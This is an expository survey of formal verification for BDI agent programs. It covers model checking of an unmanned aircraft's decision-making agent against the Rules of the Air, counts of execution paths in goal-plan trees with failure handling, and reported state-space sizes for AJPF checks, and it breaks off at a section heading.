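Before a new type of aircraft can use civil airspace, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator, such as the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), that it is safe. For a conventional aircraft, the evidence covers the airframe and its systems but not the pilot, who earns a licence separately. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, point out that if software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer must also show that it makes them safely. Regulators had not yet settled what evidence would show this. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, describe an impasse in which designers wanted clear requirements before building anything, while regulators wanted to examine an actual aircraft before setting them.

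Webster and colleagues started from the Rules of the Air, which pilots in the UK must follow. If these rules could be written in logic, a model checker could compare the agent's decisions with what the law requires of a human pilot. They stressed that following the Rules would not by itself justify certification, but thought that proof that the agent followed them would support an application.

### Three rules from 15,000 words

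The Rules run to about 15,000 words. The 2011 study used three of them:

- When two aircraft approach each other head-on and there is a danger of collision, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

The researchers avoided rules about specific heights and distances because their model of the aircraft included neither. They also wanted rules that could conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome should turn right under the first rule and left under the second.

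Many of the other rules would have been harder to formalise. Webster and colleagues describe the Rules as imprecise and ambiguous, and some depend on likelihood, expectation or the other pilot's intention. Even the three simple rules lost some detail when formalised. A pilot near an aerodrome might be "told otherwise" by a controller, by signals on the ground or by the pattern of the traffic, and the researchers replaced all of these with a single yes-or-no statement. They also relied on the sensor to determine whether there was a danger of collision.

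### Two programs and two sets of formulas

After consulting researchers at BAE Systems, the team wrote the first program, a simple model in Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker. Its four processes are the Executive, which makes the flying decisions, a sensor unit that warns the Executive about approaching objects, a navigation manager that requests changes of heading, and air traffic control, which grants or refuses permission to taxi. The sensor unit and the navigation manager send their messages at arbitrary moments, because the model contains no airspace, and Spin explores every possibility.

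The second program did much the same job, but its Executive was a BDI agent written in Gwendolen, with 44 plans. The researchers checked it with AJPF, which runs the agent program itself, and wrote the other three components as part of the Java environment model.

| Rule | Formula for the Promela model | Formula for the Gwendolen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on approach | □(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right) | □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
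| Turns near an aerodrome | □((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) → ¬(direction = Right)) | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
| Permission to taxi | □(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition → haveATCTaxiClearance) | □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

Both programs satisfied all three of their formulas. Spin needed milliseconds for each rule, and AJPF needed minutes or hours.

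The Promela version of the aerodrome formula includes ¬objectIsApproaching, so it does not apply while another aircraft is approaching, but the Gwendolen version has no such exemption. Suppose the agent is near an aerodrome, wants to change heading, has not been told otherwise and believes that an aircraft is approaching. The head-on formula then requires it to believe that its direction is right, and the Gwendolen aerodrome formula requires it not to. No program can satisfy both formulas in that state, yet the agent passed both checks.

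If the published formulas are the ones the researchers checked, the agent can never have held all of these beliefs at once. Its plans suggest a reason. When the sensor unit reports an approaching object and the navigation manager requests a new heading at the same time, the agent deals only with the object, so it may never record the belief `changeHeading`. The result would then be correct, but the formulas would not establish which rule takes priority. The Promela version does, and a regulator could read the priority directly from the formula.

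The plans also show a weakness in the head-on formula. The agent's avoidance plan records `objectIsApproaching`, which is a separate belief from the sensor's original alert, only after setting the direction to the right. Unless one of the unpublished plans also records `objectIsApproaching`, an agent that ignored every alert would never hold that belief and would satisfy the formula trivially. To rule this out, the formula would have to start from the alert.

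The formula can still catch an agent that begins to avoid an object and then turns back. Webster and colleagues tested this by changing one plan so that the agent no longer gave avoiding a collision priority over navigation. The aircraft would start turning right to avoid the object and then turn left, as it normally would near an aerodrome. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on formula. This was a realistic programming mistake, but it was a single fault that the researchers had planted, so the test gives little idea of how many faults the three formulas would miss.

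The formula itself can also be wrong. An earlier technical report on the same work, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), gives the taxi rule as □(B taxiing → ¬B taxiClearanceGiven), which would allow the agent to taxi only when it did *not* believe it had permission. The later paper removes the negation. The negation was probably a misprint, because AJPF would have reported an error as soon as a correct agent began to taxi with permission. A mistake that made the formula too easy to satisfy would have been harder to notice.

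### Turning left on purpose

Turning right is dangerous if the other aircraft is already turning to its own left, because both aircraft then move to the same side. A sensible pilot who saw the other aircraft's left wing drop would turn left instead.

Webster and colleagues added plans for this situation and changed the sensor unit so that it also reported what the other aircraft intended to do. The agent now turned left if it believed that the other aircraft would turn left. If it believed the other aircraft would turn right, or did not know, it turned right. This agent breaks the original head-on formula, so the researchers replaced the formula with one for each case, such as

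□(B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right) → B direction(right))

The agent satisfied all three, along with the aerodrome and taxi formulas.

The researchers argue that there is no real conflict with the Rules, because pilots are also expected to show "airmanship", the good judgement of a competent pilot, which sometimes means departing from a rule's wording to stay safe. On this view, a rule to do B in situation A has an unwritten exception for when B would probably cause serious trouble.

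This reading of the rule is sensible, but it is the researchers' own. They wrote the exception into both the agent and the formula, so the check shows only that the two agree. A regulator would still have to accept the exception, and somebody would have to show that a real sensor can detect which way another aircraft is about to turn. The legal question was still open in 2024. New Law Journal (2024) reported that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, was consulting on whether a self-flying aircraft should be able to depart from the rules if safety made this absolutely necessary.

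### A larger agent and 23 properties

Three years later, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) described a more complete Executive, again written in Gwendolen. The Executive controlled a virtual aircraft, VEC123, through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the departure airport to taxiing in at the destination. The team connected the Executive to a detailed flight simulator, where a separate flight control system turned its decisions into movements of the controls.

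The Executive depends on seven subsystems, which handle air traffic control messages, detection of nearby aircraft, weather and airspace reports, fuel, navigation, route planning and the state of the vehicle. It polls them, asking each in turn for new information, so that they don't flood it with messages. Polling also reduces the number of states that AJPF has to examine.

International guidance at the time required a remote pilot for any unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft. Webster and colleagues accepted this and assumed that a pilot could always take over. But they pointed out that a remotely piloted aircraft becomes fully autonomous whenever it loses contact with its pilot, so its software still needs scrutiny.

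The researchers checked 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 concern airmanship, and for these they interviewed experts about what a competent pilot does.

| Subject | Number of properties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions and keeping minimum distances | 6 | Rules of the Air |
| Getting clearance to taxi, line up and take off | 1 | Rules of the Air |
| Checking the weather before departure | 1 | Rules of the Air |
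| Continuing to poll each subsystem | 7 | Airmanship |
| Pursuing the mission and stopping when it is complete | 2 | Airmanship |
| Checking fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching | 3 | Airmanship |
| Diverting around closed airspace | 2 | Airmanship |
| Deleting old fuel readings | 1 | Airmanship |

Three of the collision rules share one formula:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

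Whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it must eventually believe that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase. The first of the three rules is about turning right. The second makes the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. The third forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to risk a collision.

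Webster and colleagues justify using the same formula on the grounds that the aircraft's design lets the Executive respond to an intruder only by changing the flight phase, so for this agent that change amounts to "all possible measures". The route planner then works out a path to the right and around the other aircraft, and the flight control system follows it. The researchers assume that both do this correctly.

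The formula would therefore hold even if the planner sent the aircraft left, straight into the intruder's path. On this point it is weaker than the 2011 formula, which required the agent to believe that it was heading right. Letting a planner choose the turn is reasonable, but compliance with most of the head-on rule then depends on the planner, which AJPF did not check. The formula also sets no deadline for entering the phase.

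### What was lost in translation

Several of the other formulas are also looser or stricter than the requirements behind them. One airmanship requirement is that the commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control. The formula is

□◇B polled(atc)

which means that the Executive polls the air traffic control subsystem again and again, forever. An agent that asked for every instruction and ignored the answers would satisfy it. Likewise, the fuel formulas require the Executive to have a belief about its fuel level before it starts a taxi, cruise or approach route, but not to believe that it has enough fuel. This does match the requirement as the researchers worded it, which was only to check the level. A passenger would presumably want more.

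The weather formula is too strict. Under the rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not set off for certain aerodromes if bad weather is forecast there for its arrival. The formula requires such an aircraft to stay in the "waiting at ramp" phase forever. An agent that waited for the weather to clear and then departed would obey the rule but violate the formula.

Some rules could not sensibly be translated literally. One forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Taken alone, this would make it impossible to land at most airports, so the formula does not apply during take-off, landing or taxiing. The researchers also had to specify requirements that nobody would write down for a person because they are so obvious, such as that the Executive should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

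Webster and colleagues also required the Executive to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes it has succeeded. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, this is blind commitment, since the agent may not give up even if it concludes that the mission is impossible. They acknowledge that letting the agent give up might be better, but chose not to allow it here.

The two properties about closed airspace show how a stricter formula can help. The first requires that if the Executive is notified of a closure, it eventually believes it has started a diversion. An agent could satisfy this by recording the belief and doing nothing else. The second requires the Executive to request a new route from the planner, receive one and then send the command to follow it. The Executive satisfied both, so in this case the result covers the agent's actions as well as its beliefs about them.

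Some rules do not fit linear temporal logic well. After landing, an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so", and neither "always" nor "eventually" expresses this. The researchers suggest either forbidding the agent to delay at its next step or using a different checker that can handle time limits. They also mention a 2012 master's thesis in which Liu formalised about sixty of the Rules in temporal logic but did not verify an agent against them. Much more of the rulebook can therefore be written in this form than either aircraft study attempted, though a regulator would have to check each translation for problems like those above.

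### Keeping 500 feet apart

In most of these checks, the environment model supplied only messages, such as an alert that another aircraft was too close. AJPF could check how the Executive responded to the alert, but not how close the aircraft came. To check the distance, the researchers built a second environment model in which both aircraft had positions, speeds and headings. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (2012) first described this work.

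The scenario was a single head-on encounter in which the intruder never changed course and both aircraft stayed at the same constant altitude. The sensor was a simple placeholder that reported any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course. The researchers had cut the Executive down from the 23 plans in its 2012 version to only those it needed for detecting and avoiding another aircraft. When the sensor detected the intruder, the unmanned aircraft turned right, and it turned back towards its route once the intruder was out of range.

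The property was

□¬B separationUnsafe

The environment model gave the Executive the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart. In this check, the belief therefore always matched the simulated world, so the formula concerned the actual distance between the aircraft.

With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the encounter had only one possible run, and the property held. The researchers then had AJPF vary the range in one-metre steps from 20,000 feet down to about 16,700 feet. This produced roughly a thousand versions, and the property held in all of them.

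They also compared the model with the flight simulator, and the two disagreed:

| Model of the encounter, with a 20,000-foot sensor range | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| AJPF's environment model, original version | 1,129 feet |
| AJPF's environment model, with a realistic turn rate | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

In the original model the aircraft changed heading instantly, for instance from 0° to 10.6°. In the simulator it turned at 0.83° per second, so the same turn would take about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the difference between the model and the simulator from 309 to 109 feet. The researchers suspected that some of the remaining difference arose because their model ignored the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. When they repeated the check with the corrected model, the property still held for every sensor range.

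The comparison was worthwhile because the original error made the aircraft look safer than it was. However, the comparison covered only the longest sensor range. At the shortest range, the original model gave a closest approach of 944 feet, according to the 2012 paper. If the simulator again put the aircraft 309 feet closer together, the distance would be about 635 feet. That is still legal, but it leaves far less room for a slow sensor or a gust of wind, neither of which the researchers modelled.

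Webster and colleagues anticipate the objection that checking a single run is just testing. They reply that AJPF checks every step of the run against a formally stated property and, if the property fails, reports the states that led to the failure. This is useful, but a good test program could also measure the distance at every step and keep a log. The thousand sensor ranges are a better reason to use model checking, although they all belong to the same encounter. The researchers note that the checker could also vary the intruder's speed, heading and starting point, but this would take longer.

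A more realistic environment model does not always give a stronger result. If a detailed model contains no intruder that triggers the sensor, AJPF never examines the plans for avoiding one. A model that simply switches the alert on and off would cover those plans. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend several environment models with different levels of detail.

### The fuel reading that stayed behind

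Most of the properties held when the researchers first checked the Executive, but some did not. They describe one failure in detail, which concerned the requirement that the agent should eventually delete each fuel reading:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. If an agent kept an old reading when a new one arrived, it would have two beliefs about its fuel. It might then use the old one and approve a route for which it had too little fuel.

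AJPF reported a violation after examining 28 new states in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The researchers reran the check in a slower mode that displays the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each stage. In the state where the error occurred, the agent still had a fuel reading of 200 litres. It also believed that it was waiting at the ramp at Sumburgh, its destination, so they first looked at the plans for approach and landing. Those plans requested a fuel reading and deleted it correctly.

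They then went through the rest of the program and found that the Executive received three readings during a flight but deleted only two.

| When the Executive receives a fuel reading | Did the original program delete it? |
|---|---|
| While planning to taxi out at the start | No |
| While planning the approach | Yes |
| While planning to taxi in after landing | Yes |

The repair added one step, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, to a plan that runs after the planner has supplied the first taxi route. AJPF then rechecked the same property and found no errors, covering 365 states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds. This check took much longer than the earlier one because AJPF found no violation at which to stop.

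The team had already flown the Executive in the simulator without noticing the fault, because they had always given the aircraft enough fuel. A simulated flight that arrived at Sumburgh almost out of fuel might have exposed it. Finding this fault is better evidence for the method than finding the one planted in 2011, because this one was accidental. But AJPF found it only because somebody had thought to require that old readings be removed. None of the three properties about checking fuel before a phase of flight would have caught it, because an agent with two fuel readings still has a belief about its fuel.

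### Evidence for a regulator

Webster and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Their main checks assumed that the sensors were always accurate, though the 2011 technical report also tried an unreliable sensor, using a different kind of model checker. The researchers also assumed that they had identified the right requirements and translated them correctly, an assumption they admit a real project could not make. AJPF itself would need to pass tool qualification, the process by which aviation authorities decide whether to trust software that produces safety evidence. The sensors, planner and flight controls would need their own certification.

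The 2011 technical report more bluntly described its models as "very simple and naive". It defended them on the grounds that many parts of a real control system, and many of the Rules, are simple too. That is plausible for rules such as the one on permission to taxi, where the agent either has clearance or does not, but less convincing for collision avoidance, where much of the difficulty is in detecting the other aircraft and flying the manoeuvre.

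No regulator appears to have used the results. The 2014 paper says only that a manufacturer could present such evidence to an authority like the CAA. In 2015, Patchett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on both studies, wrote that the research had matched the software's decisions to a pilot's "at a basic level". They thought it unlikely that anyone would ever certify an unmanned aircraft on evidence from virtual tests, but expected the method to show test teams where to concentrate their real flights. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, published by Fisher, Collins and colleagues in 2018, found that standards and regulators still "generally ignore the issue of autonomy".

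VEC123 was also a virtual prototype, so there was no aircraft for a regulator to certify. There was also no complete set of requirements to certify one against. According to the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Commission's first consultation paper, in 2024, found no technical standards for certifying the design of an unmanned aircraft. The study has since been used in teaching. Dennis and Fisher's *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023) has a chapter on certifying unmanned aircraft, with Gwendolen code and an example verification.

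## How many ways can a small agent program behave?

The researchers who flew VEC123 in a simulator missed its fuel fault because they always gave the aircraft enough fuel. To rule out such faults by testing alone, a team might have to try every route the agent can take through its plans. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that a program with only 62 actions can have about 25 trillion routes, almost all of which exist because the agent tries another plan when one fails.

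### Counting runs without failure handling

A goal-plan tree shows all the plans an agent might use for a goal. Each goal branches into alternative plans, and the agent needs only one of them to succeed. Each plan branches into subgoals, and the agent needs to achieve all of them. To make the counting manageable, Winikoff and Cranefield use regular trees with three settings:

- *j* is the number of applicable plans for each goal.
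- *k* is the number of subgoals in each plan, except for the plans at the bottom, which have none.
- *d* is the number of layers of goals.

In the examples below, a plan with subgoals has one action before the first subgoal, one between each subgoal and the next, and one after the last. A plan without subgoals consists of a single action. The agent pursues the subgoals one at a time.

Let S_d be the number of successful runs for a goal at the top of a tree with *d* layers. With one layer, the agent picks one of *j* plans and carries it out, so S₁ = j. With more layers, it picks one of *j* plans and then achieves *k* subgoals, each of which can succeed in S_(d−1) ways. The choices multiply, which gives

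S_d = j × (S_(d−1))^k

Two layers therefore give j × j^k = j^(1+k), three give j^(1+k+k²), and in general

S_d = j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1))

The exponent is simply the number of goals the agent pursues in one run, since it has *j* plans to choose from for each.

With j = k = 2 and d = 3, the top goal has two plans with two subgoals each, so there are 4 goals in the second layer, 16 in the third and 21 in total. Each goal has two plans, which makes 42 plans. Ten have subgoals and contain three actions each, while the other 32 have one action each, for a total of 62 actions. In a successful run, the agent pursues 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 goals and performs 13 actions. There are 2⁷ = 128 such runs.

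Any action can also fail. If the agent has no failure handling, the first failed action ends the run. A plan with two subgoals can fail at its first action, in its first subgoal, at its middle action, in its second subgoal or at its last action. If each subgoal can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways, the number of ways the plan can fail is

1 + F + S + SF + S²

For the plans just above the bottom layer, S and F are both 2, so each plan can fail in 13 ways. Repeating the calculation up to the top goal gives 614 failed runs.

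### What failure handling adds

Suppose a goal in the bottom layer has two plans, A and B. Without failure handling, the agent can succeed with A or succeed with B. If it can try the other plan after a failure, it can also fail with A and then succeed with B, or the reverse, which makes four successful runs. There are still two failed runs, because a run now fails only if both plans fail, and they can fail in either order.

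Higher up the tree, each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. A goal with two such plans then has

2s + 2fs successful runs and 2f² failed runs

compared with 2s and 2f without failure handling. The growth in successful runs comes from the term 2fs, which combines every way the first plan can fail with every way the second can succeed. The results then multiply again in the layer above.

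| Layers of goals (j = k = 2) | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.3 trillion | about 18 trillion |

In the three-layer tree, each of the top goal's plans can succeed in 1,048,576 ways (s) and fail in 3,019,651 ways (f). Of the 6.3 trillion successful runs, about two million come from the term 2s and the rest from 2fs.

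With more plans per goal, the agent can fail several times before it succeeds. The largest term becomes j! × f^(j−1) × s, which counts the runs in which every plan but the last fails. When *j*, *k* and *d* are all 3, the tree has 91 goals, 273 plans and 363 actions. Failure handling raises the number of successful runs from 1,594,323 to about 10¹⁰⁷. This count assumes that the agent never retries a failed plan, because otherwise the number of runs would be infinite.

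Many of these runs contain an implausible number of failures, so Winikoff and Cranefield did a separate count of the runs in which at most a tenth of the actions fail. The tree with 363 actions still has about 10⁴⁸ successful runs of this kind.

### Why programmers want it anyway

Suppose each action has a 5% chance of failing, and *j*, *k* and *d* are all 3. Without failure handling, the goal succeeds only if 25 actions in a row succeed. This has a probability of 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the goal fails 72% of the time. Failure handling cuts the failure rate to 0.81%. Each of the top goal's three plans still has about a 20% chance of failing, mostly because of its own four actions, but the goal fails only if all three plans do.

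Failure handling helps more in larger trees. With a fourth layer of goals, the chance of failure rises to 98% without failure handling but only to 0.86% with it.

These figures assume that failures are independent and that another plan is always applicable. In practice, a storm that delays the trains may also stop the buses, which makes the bus plan a poor backup. Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed the second assumption by adding a 5% chance, each time the agent looks for a plan, that none is applicable. The goal in the three-layer tree then fails 12.8% of the time with failure handling and 86% without it. Failure handling still helps a great deal, but much less than it does when another plan is always applicable.

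Failure handling makes failed runs harder to test. There are more possible failed runs than successful ones, but they are so unlikely that a tester who ran the program repeatedly would rarely see one. In *Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for verification. Failure handling makes it easier to develop robust agents but harder to reason about what they will do.

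### Checking the counts against real software

To check that their model matched a real BDI system, Winikoff and Cranefield wrote two small trees as programs in JACK, the commercial agent language. They forced the programs through every choice of plan and every combination of successful and failed actions. JACK produced exactly the runs the model predicted, 6 for the smaller tree and 162 for the larger. This is good evidence that the model handles retrying correctly. But the researchers had designed these programs to fit the model, so they needed another example to find out whether practical applications have similarly large trees.

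They chose a system that the carmaker Daimler had developed with Whitestein Technologies to manage requests to change a car's design. *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) describes how the system's agent guides each request through five main subgoals: starting the request, describing it, evaluating it, deciding on it and implementing the change. The system had 60 goals of this kind in up to seven levels, 85 plans and about 100 variables describing the situation. It also had 10 goals to maintain a condition, such as meeting a deadline.

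Winikoff and Cranefield worked from a published diagram that shows 57 goals. They counted 294,912 successful runs without failure handling. With failure handling, the number depends on how many actions each plan contains, because each action is another place where the plan can fail.

| Actions in each plan | Successful runs with failure handling |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹² |
| 2 | about 6 × 10¹⁵ |
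| 4 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

Winikoff and Cranefield consider these figures conservative because they treated every plan as a simple sequence, though some of the real plans contain branches. But the figures could also be too high, because they depend on all of a goal's plans being applicable. Burmeister and colleagues give the example of a goal with three plans for determining who is responsible for a request, each meant for a different situation. If the right plan failed, the other two would probably not apply. Burmeister and colleagues also don't mention retrying failed plans. The figure of 10²⁰ is therefore an estimate of what standard failure handling would allow in a tree of this shape, not a measurement of the Daimler system.

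Even 294,912 runs is far more than the ten scenarios Daimler tested. The developers found it a major challenge to write context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten, even though their prototype covered only a simplified version of the real process. Changing one variable could activate many goals and cause the agent to skip others.

### Are ordinary programs any easier?

Conventional software can also have a huge number of paths, so a large count alone doesn't show that agents are unusually hard to test. Winikoff and Cranefield compared their trees with ordinary programs that had one statement for each of the agent's actions. These programs could run statements in sequence or choose between alternatives, but had no loops.

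An ordinary program of *m* statements has the most paths when it is a series of three-way choices, which gives 3^(m/3) paths if *m* is a multiple of three. For 62 statements the maximum is about 7 billion paths, compared with 6.3 trillion successful runs for the agent. For 363 statements the maximum is about 5 × 10⁵⁷ paths, compared with 10¹⁰⁷ runs for the agent. Most ordinary programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Among all possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 and the average is 4.4.

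The original comparison was slightly unfair because the agents could recover from failures, while the ordinary programs had no way to handle errors. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) added exception handlers, blocks of code that run when something goes wrong, to the ordinary programs. The agents still had more paths, even when the ordinary programs used these handlers in bizarre ways.

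The comparison matches the programs by size, though, not by what they can do. An ordinary program that could recover from failures in all the same ways as the agent would need just as many paths, and would probably be much longer than 62 statements. A BDI programmer can therefore get a lot of behaviour from a short program, which is useful for writing flexible agents but makes it easy to underestimate how much there is to test.

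### Does anyone need to test every path?

Testers rarely try to cover every path through a program. They commonly use all-edges testing, or branch coverage, which requires only that the tests take every branch at least once. Ten yes-or-no choices in a row create 1,024 paths, but two tests can cover all the branches if one takes the yes branch at every choice and the other takes the no branch.

Winikoff calculated how many tests this weaker standard requires for the same trees. The last column below gives the maximum number of tests for an ordinary program of the same size in which about 1% of statements are exception handlers, a realistic proportion.

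| *j*, *k*, *d* | Actions | Successful runs with failure handling | All-edges tests for the agent | All-edges tests for an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 141 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

A team could realistically run a few thousand automated tests. An earlier calculation in Winikoff's *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016) gave about half as many for each tree. The agent needs more tests than the ordinary program in three of the four cases, but the difference is much smaller than for all paths. Turning off failure handling also makes little difference to the number of all-edges tests. Failure handling therefore has an enormous effect only when every path is treated as a separate case to test.

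Winikoff and Cranefield did so because an agent's past actions affect whether its next plan will work. Suppose an agent has to travel to work and back, and can take the train or cycle each way. Leaving failures aside, a test where it takes the train both ways and another where it cycles both ways would together cover every plan, and both would pass. But the bicycle plan described earlier ignores where the bicycle is. If the agent took the train to work, it could then try to cycle back on a bicycle that was still at home. Only a test that combined the two plans in this order would reveal the fault.

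All-edges testing can miss faults like this, and Winikoff stresses that testers regard it as a minimum even for ordinary software. All-paths testing would catch this fault, but it also gives equal weight to trillions of other combinations, most of which probably make no difference. Reasonable confidence would require a number of tests somewhere between the two, but neither analysis can determine that number.

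Testers can also start from what the agent is supposed to do. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) tested a simulation already in practical use, which models how civilians behave in a bushfire, and found requirements that it did not meet. Tests can therefore find real faults without covering every path, though they can't show that no faults remain.

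### Paths are not states

A model checker backtracks whenever it reaches a state it has already examined, so it does not have to follow all 25 trillion runs to the end. Counting the states in the tree with 62 actions shows how much work this avoids. For this count, we assume that the agent stores only its position in its current plans and which plans it has already tried for each unfinished goal. We also assume that its actions leave its beliefs and surroundings otherwise unchanged.

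1. While pursuing a goal in the bottom layer, the agent is either choosing a plan or carrying one out. It could be carrying out either of two plans, and it may or may not have already tried the other one. That makes 1 + 4 = 5 states.
2. A plan one level up has three actions and two of these goals, so it has 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 states.
3. A goal in the middle layer has 1 + 4 × 13 = 53 states, and a plan above it has 3 + 2 × 53 = 109.
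4. The top goal has 1 + 4 × 109 = 437 states. Adding one state for final success and one for final failure makes 439.

All 25 trillion runs together contain only 439 distinct states. The number of runs grows quickly because the possibilities for each subgoal multiply. The number of states grows much more slowly because the agent keeps no record of how it achieved a subgoal once it moves on, so all the successful runs for that subgoal lead to the same state.

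Testing each subgoal separately would require far fewer tests, but Winikoff and Cranefield point out that it is difficult to cover all the situations in which the agent might attempt that subgoal. They saw model checking as promising because it can cover many cases together and engineers may be able to combine results for different subgoals. In 2014, however, they considered it still limited to quite small systems, and noted that early work on model checking AgentSpeak had left out failure handling.

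Real agents also remember more than the one in this calculation. If the commuter stores the belief that its bicycle is at home, a run in which it took the train to work no longer merges with one in which it cycled. The checker has to check these runs separately, because the difference determines whether the agent can cycle home. But irrelevant beliefs separate runs too. An agent that recorded the result of every action would end each of the 25 trillion runs in a different state, and merging would save the checker very little.

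## How large an agent program can be checked exhaustively?

Researchers have used AJPF to check BDI programs with up to 44 plans, in searches that covered between 4 and about 118,000 states. These figures don't establish a maximum program size, because the number of plans is a poor predictor of the number of states. A program that keeps a satellite in formation had 33 states in one check and 16,609 in another that allowed its thrusters to fail.

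### Where the states come from

An agent's inputs are often the largest source of states. As with the rover, *n* independent yes-or-no percepts give 2ⁿ combinations at each step. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives the sizes of several checks of the satellite program, in which the inputs could change whenever the agent acted.

| What the satellite could learn | Yes-or-no percepts | Combinations | States | Time |
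|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a plan for reaching its position; it is close to its position | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Also, thruster x is broken; which fuel line x is using | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The same for thrusters x, y and z | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The three checks used different properties, so the inputs do not account for all of the growth. The researchers also limited the inputs by considering only the middle position in a line. The program has eight possible positions, and if the environment could report any combination of them, the two percepts in the first row would become 16, giving 65,536 combinations even with no thruster failures.

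Unlikely combinations can still be worth checking. The satellite program had already run in simulation and on test hardware, but model checking found cases it did not handle, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for these cases.

An agent that remembers the order of its inputs has more possible states to check. Suppose a leader is waiting for four satellites to report. If it stores only which ones have reported, it can have 2⁴ = 16 sets of beliefs. If it also stores the order, it can have 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65. With eight satellites, the figures are 256 and 109,601.

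Numbers in beliefs have a similar effect. A fuel reading that can be any whole number of litres from 0 to 200 multiplies the number of possible sets of beliefs by 201, whereas the belief "enough fuel" only doubles it. If a belief counts messages without limit, the search cannot finish.

Adding agents multiplies the states too. An agent that carries out five steps has six positions, one before the first step and one after each step. Two such agents have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of positions, and six have 46,656. In their 2011 account of AJPF, Dennis and colleagues added agents one at a time to simulated auctions and to a system in which a manager offers tasks to other agents. The number of states grew exponentially in both. States can also multiply in this way inside a single agent if it alternates between several intentions.

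### Published sizes and times

The table below adds other published checks to those of the satellite program. The main sources are the 2011 account, *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* by Dennis and colleagues, and *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, a study of program reduction by Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher. A dash marks a missing value.

| Program | Plans | Agents | States | Time | Tool |
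|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agent for an inspection robot (2025) | 1 | 1 | — | — | AJPF |
| Small aircraft program | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 s | AJPF |
| Cruise control | 9 | 1 | — | 12 s | AJPF |
| Aircraft and air traffic control | 22 | 2 | 33 | 3 s | AJPF |
| The same, with more interactions at the start | — | 2 | 343 | 13 s | AJPF |
| Task allocation, six different properties | — | 3 | 79 to 294 | — | AJPF |
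| VEC123's Executive, deletion of fuel readings | — | 1 | 365 | 1 h 59 min | AJPF |
| Satellite taking its place in a line | — | 1 | 472 | about 3.5 min | AJPF |
| Leader of four satellites, five properties | — | 1 | 1,381 to 3,333 | 11 min to 1 h 5 min | AJPF |
| Satellite with thruster failures, later check | 35 | 1 | 117,554 | about 38 min | AJPF |
| Aircraft Executive from 2011 | 44 | 1 | — | Minutes to hours | AJPF |
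| Rubbish-collecting robots | — | 2 | 23,655 | 9 h | AJPF |
| Rubbish-collecting robots, translated | — | 2 | 236,946 | 18 h | Java PathFinder |
| Rubbish-collecting robots, translated | — | 2 | 333,413 | 65 s | Spin |

These figures come from different computers and versions of the tools, so they are not a ranking. Even checks of the same property can differ widely. Checking the property about thruster failures produced 16,609 states in 79 minutes in the original study, but 117,554 states in 38 minutes when Winikoff and colleagues did it. They used a different computer, but do not explain why there were seven times as many states.

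### Why a few hundred states can take hours

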